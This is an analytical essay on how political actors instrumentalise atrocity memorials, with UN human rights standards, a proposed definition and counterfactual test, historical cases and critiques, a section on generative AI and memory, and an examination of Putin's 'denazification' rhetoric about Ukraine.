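# Political Instrumentalisation of Atrocity Memorials and the Effect of Generative AI

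## Memorialisation and the people who shape it

Memorialisation means the public practices, places, dates and works by which a society remembers an atrocity and its victims. Political actors (governments, parties, movements and the people who work for them) are keenly interested in it because an accepted account of who suffered and who was guilty helps them win an election, justify a war or discredit an opponent. Using commemoration for such short-term goals is called instrumentalisation. Generative AI systems, which produce new text, images, sound or video on request, have made accounts of the past much cheaper to produce, but it is not yet known how far they will make instrumentalisation more common or more effective.

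*Memorialization processes* (Shaheed, 2014) sorts forms of memorialisation into authentic sites, such as former torture centres and mass graves; symbolic sites, such as monuments, renamed streets and museums; and activities, such as reburials, parades and public apologies. Farida Shaheed was then the UN Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

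A memorial's site is often the place where the crime happened. The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais passed a law to create a human rights memorial in the former headquarters of the DOPS, a political police force central to repression under the dictatorship. Twenty-six years later, the authorities have not officially converted the building, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *A Map Is Not a Memorial* (2026).

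An authority can establish a day of remembrance without building anything. In the early 1990s, Chad's commission of inquiry into the rule of Hissène Habré asked for the second Sunday of December to be a day of prayer for his victims. Days of remembrance cause disputes too. When the UN General Assembly considered one for the Srebrenica genocide in 2024, some states abstained, and Nunez records their complaint that "selective amnesia" was becoming the norm and that friends and enemies deserved the same judgement.

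Testimony archives hold the recorded words of survivors and witnesses. One platform, Let Them Speak, allows readers to search Holocaust testimonies for a word and collect the fragments that contain it. Such archives are fragile, mostly because of poor funding and planning. According to Scoop's *States Must Prioritise Documentation In Transitional Justice Processes* (2025), Bernard Duhaime, the UN Special Rapporteur on truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence, complained that national and international bodies still treat the recording and preservation of testimony as an afterthought.

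The wording of an official apology can be expensive for a state. At the World Conference against Racism in Durban in 2001, states acknowledged and regretted the suffering that slavery and colonialism had caused. Shaheed attributes the stormy sessions to the fear among some Western countries that a duty to repent would lead to claims for compensation.

### What remembrance is for

The purpose of memorials has changed considerably over time. Greek city states built their battlefield memorials of wood so that they would rot and former enemies could make peace. Later memorials honoured soldiers who died in the line of duty, and victims of atrocities have become the main focus only since the 1980s. In the current formulation, given by Salvioli (2023) in *International legal standards underpinning the pillars of transitional justice*, memorialisation should preserve accurate accounts of the violations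 and the harm to all victims, and pass them on, so that victims regain their dignity and the crimes do not recur.

Memorialisation is meant to give victims recognition, and the UN General Assembly has counted commemoration and public apology as forms of reparation since 2005. It is also meant to preserve evidence from people who want to destroy it. King Leopold II of Belgium ordered the destruction of archives on the violence in his Congo Free State, and many governments have since done the same. In a 2026 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Forgione and Mahadinah point out that prosecutors can use material from a memorial project decades later because war crimes have no statute of limitations.

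Prevention is the most ambitious of these aims and has the least evidence. The idea is that people who understand how dehumanisation led to killing will recognise it when it starts again. Nunez notes that, after decades of research on transitional justice, researchers still have a limited understanding of what memorialisation in particular achieves. The well-known cases are hard to interpret. Germany is usually cited as a success, but nobody can say how much its memorials contributed, because later trials in German courts, books, school visits to concentration camps and television dramas all influenced the same population over the same decades. In the former Yugoslavia, an international tribunal convicted senior leaders from several sides, but wartime propaganda still shapes what many people there believe about the war.

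### Collective memory and the choices it requires

Most writing on the subject goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who died in Buchenwald in 1945. Halbwachs argued in the 1920s that people remember as members of groups. A family, a church or a social class supplies the framework of dates, places, words and priorities that its members use to recall even their own lives. Collective memory, in his sense, is the past that a group shares in this way and keeps rebuilding in light of its present concerns.

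If he is right, somebody has to assemble the account that the public remembers, because there is no recording to play back. Shaheed lists the decisions this involves: which narrative to promote, how soon after the events and for how long, whether on a central square or somewhere that people must make an effort to visit, who pays, and whom to consult. Leaving an event out is also a decision. A string of memorials in West Africa marks the transatlantic slave trade, but Shaheed could find no monument on the continent to the captives of the trans-Saharan and intra-African trades. Some African historians have criticised this omission because it absolves local actors.

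*The Eye that Cries*, a monument in Lima, lists the names of people who died in Peru's civil war. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Peru to make sure that it included everyone whom the court had declared dead in its judgment on the Castro Castro prison. Among them were 41 jailed members of the Shining Path, a guerrilla movement that much of the population considers terrorist. These prisoners had died when the state put down a prison riot. The court reasoned that people whom a state kills unlawfully are victims, whatever they did before. A furious argument followed and stopped work on the monument. The 41 names had been on it all along, but nobody had paid attention to them until the court used the word "victims".

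### The human rights standard

Transitional justice is the set of measures a society takes after mass abuse under a dictatorship or in a war. For a long time the standard list had four pillars: truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence. Fabián Salvioli, Duhaime's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, added memory as the fifth in *Memorialization processes in the context of serious violations of human rights* (2020). He argued that the other four cannot work without it, because a society that has forgotten a crime will neither prosecute it nor compensate anyone for it. The five-pillar list has caught on, and Forgione and Mahadinah use it as a matter of course.

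The legal basis for memorialisation is weaker than the word "pillar" suggests. Most human rights treaties do not mention it, as Salvioli acknowledged in 2023. He derives the duty from the general obligation to guarantee human rights and from two UN texts that are not treaties. One is a set of principles against impunity, which gives states a duty to preserve the memory of violations and to guard against denial. The other is the General Assembly's 2005 resolution on reparation. The Inter-American Court has gone furthest, ordering individual states to build museums, broadcast documentaries and rename public places. Its judgments bind the states concerned. Courts and campaigners can also cite the rapporteurs' reports, but these are not binding.

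Both rapporteurs borrow the idea of "dialogic truth" from Albie Sachs, the South African anti-apartheid activist and judge. It holds that a society should argue openly about the causes of past violence and who bears responsibility, and that no single official account should end the debate. Shaheed emphasises plurality and even says that the conversation about the past does more good than the monument it produces. Salvioli is more concerned with the limits of plurality. He treats the findings of truth commissions and courts as a verified minimum that no memory policy may deny or play down. The two positions are compatible as long as a commission or court has issued findings. The standard gives much less guidance where none has, or where the government appointed a compliant one.

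Shaheed and Salvioli both warn against political manipulation of memory. Shaheed describes actors who use memorials to fix the categories of hero, perpetrator and victim, which leaves some of the dead unacknowledged and sets groups competing over who suffered most. She also warns of nationalist propaganda that revives old humiliations to justify new aggression, and of governments that put up a monument for short-term gain in the hope that it will "close the book". Salvioli also criticises leaders who use past defeats, sometimes centuries old, to stir up a desire for revenge. He adds that when a state shelves its truth commission's report, it leaves a gap in the public account that opportunists fill. His 2023 summary of the standard says that memory policies must avoid "the manipulation of memory for political gain". In 2024 Duhaime told a General Assembly committee that the denial, distortion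 and politicisation of past abuses had grown in recent years, partly because of technology, according to the United Nations' *Expert Warns Third Committee of Rise in Past Crime Denials, Urging Justice*.

These prohibitions are hard to define and to enforce. Shaheed recommends that states refrain from using memorialisation to further their own political agendas, yet she also writes that memorial dynamics are "always political processes". She praises Willy Brandt for kneeling at the Warsaw Ghetto monument in 1970 and Nelson Mandela for visiting the Voortrekker Monument, which many people saw as a symbol of apartheid. Both were political acts by working politicians, so the rule cannot exclude all politics, and neither rapporteur offers a test for distinguishing such acts from propaganda. Salvioli wants states to prevent the mass dissemination of false information about past violations, subject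 to the usual limits on restricting speech. But states would then be enforcing rules that they have the strongest motive to break. Memory laws, which prescribe, protect or forbid statements about the past, have the same problem.

### Who controls what

States hold most of the physical and legal means of memorialisation. They manage public space, maintain monuments, set the school curriculum and the calendar of official days, and can fund all of this for decades. They also hold official records of the crimes. Germany opened the archives of the Stasi, the East German secret police, but in El Salvador, Salvioli found it practically impossible to see the relevant military records more than thirty years after some of the crimes.

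A political party lacks the state's means until it wins power, but it has its own speakers, rallies and press, and it can choose which anniversaries to mark and whose graves its leaders visit. The choice of graves matters more than it may seem to, since Shaheed observes that the burial places of war criminals become more politicised once senior officials start visiting them.

Survivors and bereaved families control their own testimony, and therefore much of a memorial's legitimacy. In some countries, relatives of the missing have rejected proposed memorials because they feared the authorities would use a monument as an excuse to leave the mass graves closed. But survivors and families tend to lose influence once they have testified. Shaheed found that victims too often give their testimony and then hear nothing about the decisions that follow.

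Museums decide what to collect and how to show it, and most visitors take the result as authoritative. Some curators have abused that trust for effect. Shaheed mentions a report that one museum built a false floor beneath hundreds of victims' shoes so that the pile would make a greater impression. Funders can also influence curators, whether the money comes from a government at home or a donor abroad. The American government helped fund the memorial at Srebrenica-Potočari, and on a visit to Peru in 2008, Angela Merkel offered two million dollars for a museum of memory.

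Online platforms own no memorial sites and few archives, but they set the rules on what users may post and design the systems that determine which posts and pages people see. Salvioli argued in 2020 that social media companies should answer for negligence when they let incitement to atrocity spread. He had in mind Myanmar, where UN investigators found signs that surges of online hate speech coincided with outbreaks of violence against the Rohingya.

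### From retrieval to generation

Until recently, the AI that people used to learn about an atrocity was mostly a search engine. Programs called crawlers copy web pages into an index. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the indexed pages by estimated relevance and returns a list of links with short excerpts. The engine's owner can therefore influence what people read. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which search engines relied on a small set of sources, often ones that repeated a state's narrative, or favoured a single atrocity site at the expense of others. But readers can follow each link and find out whether the author is a museum, a ministry or a denier.

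Some systems that feel like conversation work in the same way. The Shoah Foundation has produced holograms of Holocaust survivors that answer visitors' questions. For each question, software selects the best-fitting answer from a finite database of recordings, so visitors hear only words that a survivor has spoken.

Generative tools compose new text and images. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from a very large amount of text to estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To write an answer, it selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, hundreds of times for a few paragraphs. Image generators use different mathematics but also build new pictures from patterns in their training data. Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain in 500 characters what had happened at Sobibor, a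 Nazi killing centre in occupied Poland, and asked a tool called Rytr for a digital memorial with the victims in oil paint. Each output took seconds to generate. The painting is not a witness's record of what the victims looked like, and a reader who doubts a sentence in the text has no source page to check because the text is not an excerpt from a document.

The same technology has uses that the rapporteurs would welcome. It can sift scattered archives and spare researchers some of the repeated exposure to accounts of violence. Forgione and Mahadinah cite a chatbot at Colombia's Truth Commission and an AI-supported archive project in Chile. The two kinds of system have also become less distinct, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer and list the pages they used, which makes their claims partly traceable again. But the chatbot still writes the sentences itself, so readers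 need to open those pages to know whether they support what it wrote.

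## What counts as instrumentalisation

Shaheed and Salvioli condemned the political manipulation of memory without saying how to recognise it. Makhortykh and colleagues come closer to a definition in a passing mention. Their list of the difficulties that memorialisation faces includes efforts to instrumentalise it, "which subordinate social needs to short-term political gains".

The only source they cite for this formula is Letschert and Van Boven's *Providing Reparation in situations of Mass Victimization* (2011), a book chapter about reparation for victims of international crimes. It deals with who counts as a victim, how an individual right to a remedy can work when there are very many victims, and whether reparation should include development goals. Memorialisation is not its main subject, but Letschert and Van Boven describe similar politics, writing that many societies have no genuine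 interest in the fate of victims and that some authorities refuse to admit any wrong. The formula therefore owes something to the literature on reparation, but it has to be judged on its own merits.

"Social needs" is the vague part. Makhortykh and colleagues give it some content when they list what memorialisation is for, which includes tending to the dead, honouring people who resisted, countering distortion and preventing a repetition. A commemoration can fail at any of these through incompetence or lack of money. It counts as instrumentalised only under three conditions:

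- A political actor pursues a goal other than remembrance, such as votes, support for a war or damage to a rival.
- The goal is near: an election, a parliamentary vote, a military campaign.
- The goal explains some change in what people remember, and victims or the record pay for that change.

The change may concern who appears on the list of the dead, which crimes the speech mentions, what present event the speaker compares them to, or who gets to speak. A ceremony harms victims when it leaves them out or uses them for a cause they never agreed to. Salvioli sets a similar limit. He accepts that memory work cannot escape present politics, but says that it must never victimise people again by giving their suffering too little weight. The record is damaged when the account becomes less true or less complete. Both harms then affect society, for example when groups of victims start competing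 because the authorities back some of them and ignore the rest.

The short time horizon is the hardest of the three conditions to defend. A ruling party that manipulates commemoration for thirty years does more harm than one that does it for a month, and it would be odd if persistence excused it. But such a policy usually consists of episodes, each with its own near-term goal, that can be judged separately. The condition is useful because it excludes cases such as a state that teaches three generations of schoolchildren about its own crimes in the hope of a more democratic public. That goal is also political, but no officeholder can benefit from it within months.

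### A counterfactual test

One way to check for the third condition is to ask whether the commemoration would keep its form without the political gain. Suppose a government opens a memorial three weeks before an election, and the wall omits the dead of a minority that votes for the opposition. The election explains the omission if the names would have been included in a non-election year, but not if historians had already left them out for lack of documents. It is best to check one feature at a time (the date, the list, the speakers, the comparisons), since the gain may explain one but not the others.

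Investigators cannot observe how a leader would have marked the same anniversary had there been no election, and politicians rarely write down that they are exploiting the dead, so investigators have to rely on comparisons. They can ask what the same leader did on this anniversary when there was no vote, what a politician with similar beliefs and nothing to gain did, and whether the story changed when the country changed allies. The answers are evidence about motive, and sometimes good evidence, but they will not expose an actor who has always told the same convenient story.

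Mixed motives are a more serious problem because they can make the test give the wrong answer. A leader may both grieve sincerely and want votes, and either motive alone may be enough to produce the same one-sided speech. The leader would then give that speech even with no votes to gain, and so passes the test, although the speech harms the victims it ignores as much as one given only for votes. A party that wants an angry speech about an old massacre can also choose a speaker who means every word. She would hold the same views if the party had nothing to gain, but it would not have given her a platform. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to the party as well as the speaker.

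The counterfactual test can also flag harmless cases. An unpopular cabinet might fund a museum that survivors have wanted for decades, purely to win their votes. The museum would not exist without the expected political gain, so it meets the test. Yet the survivors get what they asked for, the public learns something true, and nobody is worse off. The definition must therefore include harm. The test can show that a commemoration depends on political gain, but researchers still have to find out whether it harmed anyone, and whom.

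### Denial, distortion, trivialisation and revision

Instrumentalisation describes why a political actor changes a commemoration and who loses by it, whereas several related terms describe what a speaker does to the facts or meaning of an atrocity. An act of instrumentalisation can therefore also fit any of those terms, or none of them.

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted influential but legally non-binding definitions of Holocaust denial and distortion in 2013. IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* defines denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place, which may include casting doubt on the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the intention to destroy the Jewish people. Distortion covers, among other things, excusing Nazi Germany's collaborators, grossly minimising the number of victims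 against reliable sources, and blaming Jews for their own genocide. IHRA's *Countering Holocaust distortion* states that people can distort unintentionally, out of ignorance. Instrumentalisation, by contrast, is always deliberate, because it requires someone pursuing an aim. Someone who denies the gas chambers on a blog that serves no party is therefore engaged only in denial, and a tour guide who muddles the death toll is engaged only in distortion. A minister who plays down the crimes of wartime collaborators because their admirers vote for the minister's party is engaged in both distortion and instrumentalisation.

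Trivialisation makes an atrocity seem less serious by equating it with something much smaller, even if nothing false is said about the atrocity itself. IHRA gives the example of demonstrators who used Holocaust imagery in protests against COVID-19 containment measures. A movement that makes such a comparison to defeat a bill is also instrumentalising the atrocity, whereas a person who makes it in a quarrel with a neighbour is only showing bad taste.

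Historians' revision can look like distortion because both may lower a death toll. For decades the memorial at Auschwitz put the number of dead at four million. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, used the numbers of people deported to the camp to estimate about 1.1 million, which is now the accepted figure. Deniers seized on the correction. But Piper had changed the figure because of evidence that other historians could check, and he would have had to change it again if they had found more evidence. IHRA's wording allows such revision, since it condemns low figures only where they contradict reliable sources.

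An allegation of instrumentalisation can also repeat an old antisemitic charge against Jews as a people. IHRA counts it as denial to accuse Jews of creating or exaggerating the Holocaust for political or financial gain, and Against Holocaust Distortion's *What is distortion* lists as a form of distortion the accusation that Jews are "using" the Holocaust. A responsible allegation has to name the actor, the commemoration and the change, rather than claim that "they" exploit their dead.

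### When every fact is right

An exhibition about a massacre can be instrumentalised even if all its photographs, names and figures are correct. In a hypothetical case, a government opens such an exhibition in the week that parliament votes on a war against the country whose army did the killing. Survivors sit behind the minister, who has not told them that the speech will end with a call for war. The exhibition covers 1943 but stops before 1945, when soldiers from the government's own side burned villages across the border.

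Part of the problem is omission, so one could call the exhibition a distortion. AJAR, a human rights organisation in Asia, warns of memorials that promote a victor's account and deny what other victims went through. A curator could fix the omission by adding a room on 1945, but the exhibition would still be instrumentalised because it would still use survivors' faces to support a war that some of them may oppose. Heidi Grunebaum, who writes about memory after mass violence, has a related concern that public memorials can flatten what people lived through, or mobilise it for nationalist projects that justify new exclusions. A memorial can flatten people's experiences in this way even if its captions are accurate.

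### Four hard cases

Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, knelt at the monument to the Warsaw Ghetto on 7 December 1970, the day he signed a treaty with Poland that accepted its western border. He had an immediate political goal, since parliament in Bonn still had to ratify the treaty. It is much harder to identify anyone he harmed. He said nothing false and took nothing from the dead, and he acknowledged the victims in a way no German chancellor had before. The political gain at home was doubtful too, since 48 per cent of West Germans in a poll for the magazine *Der Spiegel* found the gesture excessive and 41 per cent found it appropriate. Hardly any newspaper in communist Poland printed the photograph of him kneeling. If the censors acted to keep West Germany useful as an enemy, their decision fits the definition of instrumentalisation better than Brandt's gesture does.

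The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo began to gather in front of the presidential palace in Buenos Aires in 1977 to demand the return of the children whom the military dictatorship had abducted. Their protest was political from the first day, but its whole purpose was to help the victims, and the mothers sought an answer from the government rather than power for themselves. The movement's later years are harder to judge. It split in 1986, and the wing under Hebe de Bonafini rejected exhumations and compensation, which other relatives wanted. Those relatives had reason to object, but it is difficult to identify a short-term gain that explains Bonafini's position, which won her little support in government at the time. A critic could more plausibly look for such a gain after her wing allied itself with the presidents Néstor Kirchner and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner.

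In May 1999 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked a congress of his party, the Greens, to support NATO's air war over Kosovo. He told the delegates that he had learned "never again war" and also "never again Auschwitz". His goal was political, and the vote was hours away. Some survivors of the camps publicly objected to the comparison. Their objection was reasonable, because Serbian forces were expelling and killing Kosovo Albanians but had built nothing like Auschwitz. But one purpose of memorialisation is to prevent a repetition, and a rule against applying the lesson would defeat that purpose. The counterfactual test counts in Fischer's favour, because he had also urged his party to reconsider its pacifism in 1995, after the massacre at Srebrenica, when he was in opposition and had no war to defend. Whether the speech was instrumentalisation depends on whether the comparison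 misrepresented either event badly enough to count as a harm, and informed people still disagree about this.

Suppose an anniversary falls five days before an election, and a candidate lays a wreath as she does every year. The television coverage helps her, but as long as the organisers read the same names in the same order, the commemoration has not changed and her gain is incidental. If they cut the reading from forty minutes to ten so that she can speak live on the evening news, that is instrumentalisation, though of a rather petty kind. The definition allows for degrees, and many of the cases it covers will be minor.

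### The objection that all commemoration serves the present

A more radical critic would say that these distinctions are hopeless. IPEV (2019), an international panel of researchers on how societies leave violence behind, rejects the idea of memory work as an innocent, "pre-political" monument to victims. One can push this a good deal further:

1. Nobody can retrieve the past as it was. People rebuild it from the standpoint of the present.
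2. Groups rebuild it in ways that suit their present needs, such as unity or authority.
3. So every commemoration, including the admirable ones, serves somebody's present purposes.
4. A feature that all commemorations share cannot separate the abused ones from the rest.
5. So people who call a commemoration "instrumentalised" are only saying that they dislike its politics.

The first premise comes from Halbwachs, who argued in *On Collective Memory* that people reconstruct the past "on the basis of the present". One of his examples was the Holy Land, where pilgrims in different centuries pictured the life of Jesus very differently.

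*The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983) supports the second premise. Eric Hobsbawm, a British historian, defined an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that instil values through repetition and so imply continuity with the past, although that continuity is largely made up. The pageantry of the British monarchy looks ancient but dates mostly from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In Switzerland, the builders of the federal state turned existing folk songs and shooting contests into national festivals with processions, gun salutes and new patriotic songs, many written by schoolmasters. Some nationalists who lacked a suitable past forged one, as with the supposedly medieval Czech manuscripts.

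Hobsbawm is awkward to cite in support of the conclusion, though. He could call a continuity made up only because he compared the tradition with the historical record, and he insisted that living traditions differ from invented ones. If premise 4 were right, he could not have made that distinction in his book.

Barry Schwartz, an American sociologist, attacked the second premise. He spent much of his career studying the reputations of Washington and Lincoln, and found that they changed less than present needs would predict. After the Civil War, Americans began to picture Washington as a more ordinary man, but the older image of him as remote and dignified survived alongside the new one. It should have disappeared if the present shaped everything. Schwartz concluded that collective memory is both a mirror of a society and a lamp that shows it where to go. Halbwachs also knew that groups hold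 on to old frameworks, so this does not refute him. But it does mean that political actors work with memories that are hard to change, and that others can notice when those memories change suddenly.

Jeffrey Olick, another American sociologist, separates two ideas that are conflated in the third step of the argument. People may select from the past because they cannot help seeing it through their own experience and culture, or they may manipulate it for a particular purpose. Everyone selects in the first way all the time, but it doesn't follow that everyone manipulates the past. In his work on West German commemorations of 8 May 1945, the day of the surrender, Olick also showed that speakers respond to earlier speeches as well as to the needs of the moment. A chancellor who speaks on that day inherits a form and has to justify departing from it. That form gives the definition the baseline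 it needs for measuring change.

Premise 4 fails even if the earlier premises hold, because all commemorations may serve the present, but not all of them omit victims. The objection does succeed against a more optimistic view. IJR's *Memorialisation and its controversies*, a policy brief on Burundi from a South African institute, calls memorialisation inclusive and democratic "in essence" unless somebody distorts it for political reasons, but memorialisation has no such pure state. The critic is also right that, in ordinary usage, most people apply the term "instrumentalisation" to their opponents. The remedy is to apply the three conditions to one's own side as well, which does not require a different concept.

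### Todorov and Ricoeur on the uses of memory

If using the past for present purposes is unavoidable, it matters which uses are good. In *Los abusos de la memoria*, the Bulgarian-French critic Tzvetan Todorov considered judging them by their results, preferring, for instance, a memory that leads to peace over one that leads to war. He then proposed a criterion that can be applied before the results are known. The essay grew out of a talk he gave at a 1992 Auschwitz Foundation conference in Brussels, as Belpoliti (2019) recounts in *Gli abusi della memoria*.

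Todorov distinguishes literal from exemplary memory. In literal memory ("literal" here does not mean accurate), people don't apply a painful event to other situations. They trace its causes and consequences, pursue everyone connected with the original wrongdoer, and let the injury spread over the whole of life. In exemplary memory, people accept that the event was unique but also treat it as one instance of a more general kind, which helps them understand new situations involving different people. Literal memory links the crime to whoever stood near it (contiguity), while exemplary memory links it to similar events (resemblance). Todorov even says that exemplary memory is usually called justice, because a law also turns one person's accusation into a general rule. He admits that victims suffer when their story becomes one case among others.

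Todorov's view answers the presentist objection because he prefers memory that people put to use. He criticises remembrance for its own sake and writes that making memory sacred is another way of making it sterile. Salvioli borrows his phrase "tyranny of memory" to describe messages that confine people to the status of victims in order to justify new violence.

Todorov's distinction is not a test for instrumentalisation, however, because exemplary memory can be instrumentalised too. Fischer's speech was purely exemplary memory, and so is nearly every war speech that mentions Munich or Auschwitz. Todorov recognised that some lessons are bad, and said that people can judge lessons, unlike literal memories, by universal and rational standards. One possible standard is that whoever draws a general lesson from an atrocity must also apply it when doing so is inconvenient. A leader who cites a past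 genocide to condemn an enemy but stays silent when an ally commits the same acts is not treating the lesson as general.

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, in *Memory, History, Forgetting*, was more interested in how the abuse works. He places manipulated memory between memory blocked by trauma and memory imposed by an authority as an obligation. He argues that a group's identity is fragile because it has to last through time, other groups seem to threaten it, and it usually rests on founding violence that one side celebrates and the other remembers as a humiliation. Ideology is meant to strengthen that identity and justify whoever rules, and it does so through narrative. Every story leaves things out, so a narrator can shift the emphasis, recast the main characters or begin a year later without saying anything false. People in power can then teach and celebrate the result as the authorised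 version. The exhibition that stopped before 1945 works in this way.

Ricoeur's concept is wider than instrumentalisation, because an ideology may shape a nation for a century without anyone having an election in mind. He also gives another reply to the critic who thinks all memory serves interests equally. In *Phenomenological Sketch of Memory*, part of the same book, he speaks of memory's "truthful ambition" and points out that nobody reproaches imagination for being unreliable. People complain that a memory is false because remembering aims at what happened, and the complaint would make no sense if commemoration were only a tool.

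### Whether a duty to remember invites abuse

Some writers blame instrumentalisation on the duty to remember. David Rieff, an American journalist who reported on the war in Bosnia, argues in *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) that collective memory is closer to myth than to history, and that political leaders can use it because people hold it sacred. In Belgrade in 1993, an aide to a Serbian nationalist politician handed Rieff a slip of paper bearing only the date 1453, the year Constantinople fell to the Ottomans. Rieff also scorns the idea that remembrance prevents atrocities, since decades of "never again" did not stop the killing in Rwanda or at Srebrenica. He grants that forgetting is unjust to the past, but argues that remembering can also be unjust to the present, and that societies must sometimes choose peace.

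The sociologist Lea David argues in *Against Standardization of Memory* (2017) and the book *The Past Can't Heal Us* (2020) that human rights bodies have turned a moral appeal into a standard of proper remembrance, under which societies must face their past, accept a duty to remember and put victims at the centre. Salvioli's fifth pillar is a good example of this standard. In her account, governments learn to make a show of meeting the standard for foreign audiences while they pursue nationalist aims at home. Because recognition now goes to victims, groups also have a reason to compete for victim status, which hardens the ethnic divisions along which they fought. Her evidence comes from the Western Balkans and from Israel and Palestine.

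These arguments have some support among people who favour memorialisation. Barsalou and Baxter, in *The Urge to Remember*, a report for practitioners, say that it can help a society recover or "crystallize a sense of victimization". *Memorialization and Democracy* considers the risk as great as the promise, but also says that ignoring the past can only hamper the search for stability. Even Salvioli cites a UN inquiry into the wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that warned against vengeful memorialisation.

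A weakness of Rieff's proposal is that somebody has to organise the forgetting. For more than thirty years, the Salvadoran state declined to prosecute the crimes of the civil war, and Salvioli found an institutional system of denial and forgetting that had left deep rifts in society and made the victims invisible. Forgetting there was also a political use of the past, which served the perpetrators as selective remembrance serves nationalists elsewhere, and it harmed the victims. Rieff could answer that he recommends forgetting only where memory feeds a conflict, but somebody must decide where that is, and the people with the most to hide will be eager to influence the decision.

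David's cases are hard to generalise from. Both regions have unresolved disputes over territory and identity, and their nationalists would probably have fought over the dead with or without a UN standard. Showing that the standard made things worse would require a comparison with similar societies that never adopted it. The advocates have no such comparison either, and as Nunez notes, little is known about what memorialisation achieves.

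Another reply is that poor execution is to blame. *Repairing Symbolic Reparations*, by Greeley, Orwicz and colleagues, examines memorials in the Inter-American human rights system and argues that some turn out useless or even harmful because courts treat memorialisation as a legal remedy without having worked out how it is supposed to repair anything. This is partly right, since a court that orders a monument but ignores schools, archives and the neighbours will often get a neglected monument. But if defenders attribute every failure to bad design, no failure can count as evidence against memorials. Better design also doesn't answer David's charge about incentives, because the more carefully a state honours victims, the more a politician gains by deciding who they are.

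## Using past atrocities against present opponents

A politician who gets to decide who the victims were can also decide who counts as their killers' successor today. The method has three steps:

1. The politician picks an atrocity whose moral meaning the audience already accepts. Nobody in Russia needs convincing that the Nazi invasion was evil.
2. The politician identifies a present opponent with the perpetrators. The link can be one of descent ("heirs of"), of shared symbols, or of resemblance between the old crime and what the opponent is doing now.
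3. The politician attaches a demand to the commemoration, such as sending troops or refusing to negotiate. People who reject the demand then seem to betray the dead.

The second step usually has the weakest support, because condemning the Nazis gives an audience no reason to think that a particular foreign government resembles them. The comparison also makes compromise harder, since critics are likely to liken any talks with "Nazis" to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Yet Joschka Fischer followed the same steps in his Kosovo speech, and so does anyone who sincerely warns that a genocide is about to recur. Whether a speaker is instrumentalising the atrocity depends on the definition's three conditions (another goal, a near date, and a harmful change in what people remember).

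### Russia's war against Ukraine

On 18 March 2014, two days after Russia staged a referendum in occupied Crimea, Vladimir Putin asked the Russian parliament to annex the peninsula. Protests had just driven Ukraine's president from office, and Putin called the new authorities in Kyiv "ideological heirs of Bandera, Hitler's accomplice during World War II" (translation from The Nation's *Full Text and Analysis of Putin’s Crimea Speech*). Few people outside the region knew the name. Motyl's *Putin’s ghost under the bed* explained that Putin was using Bandera as a bogeyman who stood for everything bad about Ukrainians.

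Putin announced the full-scale invasion early on 24 February 2022, in a speech that the Russian Federation (2022) later attached to a letter to the International Court of Justice. He spent most of it on NATO and on Western wars in Iraq and Libya, but he used the Second World War to argue that Russia had to act at once. He said the Soviet Union had tried to appease Germany in 1940 and 1941 and had lost millions of lives as a result: "We will not make this mistake the second time." He accused NATO countries of backing neo-Nazis in Ukraine who would kill civilians in Crimea as "Hitler's accomplices" had done. He promised to end a "genocide" in the Donbas and to "denazify" the country. He told Ukrainian soldiers that their grandfathers had not fought the Nazis so that neo-Nazis could take power, and urged them to lay down their arms and go home.

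Denazification after 1945 meant removing Nazis from public office in a country that had surrendered. Three days before the invasion, Putin had also threatened Ukraine with "decommunisation", saying that the Bolsheviks had created the country. Belavusau, Gliszczyńska-Grabias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shadows of History* that he used both words without their original meaning to deny that Ukraine was a legitimate state.

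The accusation draws on real events. Stepan Bandera led the more radical wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), which hoped that Germany would help it win a state. The Nachtigall battalion, a unit of Ukrainian volunteers under German command, entered Lviv on 30 June 1941. On the same day Bandera's followers proclaimed a Ukrainian state there and promised to cooperate with Nazi Germany. Their militia took part in the pogrom that followed, and historians still disagree about how far Nachtigall soldiers joined in. Ukrainian auxiliary police assisted the Germans, who shot about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in Kyiv in September 1941. From 1943 the OUN's partisan army killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians. *High-Risk Memories* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) lists the OUN and Nachtigall among the subjects that the Kremlin often uses to demonise Ukrainians, and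 says that Ukrainian politicians also exploited wartime atrocities in the 2000s. President Viktor Yushchenko made Bandera a Hero of Ukraine in 2010, but a court later annulled the award.

None of this made the Ukrainian government Nazi. The Germans arrested Bandera within days of the proclamation and held him until 1944. Several million Ukrainians fought in the Red Army, far more than served with the nationalists or the Germans. The main far-right parties ran together in the 2019 parliamentary election and won just over 2 per cent of the vote. President Volodymyr Zelensky, whose country Putin said he would "denazify", is a Jew who lost relatives in the Holocaust. As for the alleged genocide, the UN human rights office counted 25 civilians killed in the Donbas conflict in 2021.

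In its letter to the International Court of Justice, the Russian government based the invasion on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter and said that Putin's reference to genocide merely described "a general humanitarian environment". The court observed in March 2022 that it had no evidence of a genocide, though Russia had not attended the hearing. Outside court, Russian officials make a moral case. They point to the streets that Ukrainian cities have named after Bandera, and they protested loudly when Canada's parliament applauded a Ukrainian veteran of a Waffen-SS division in September 2023.

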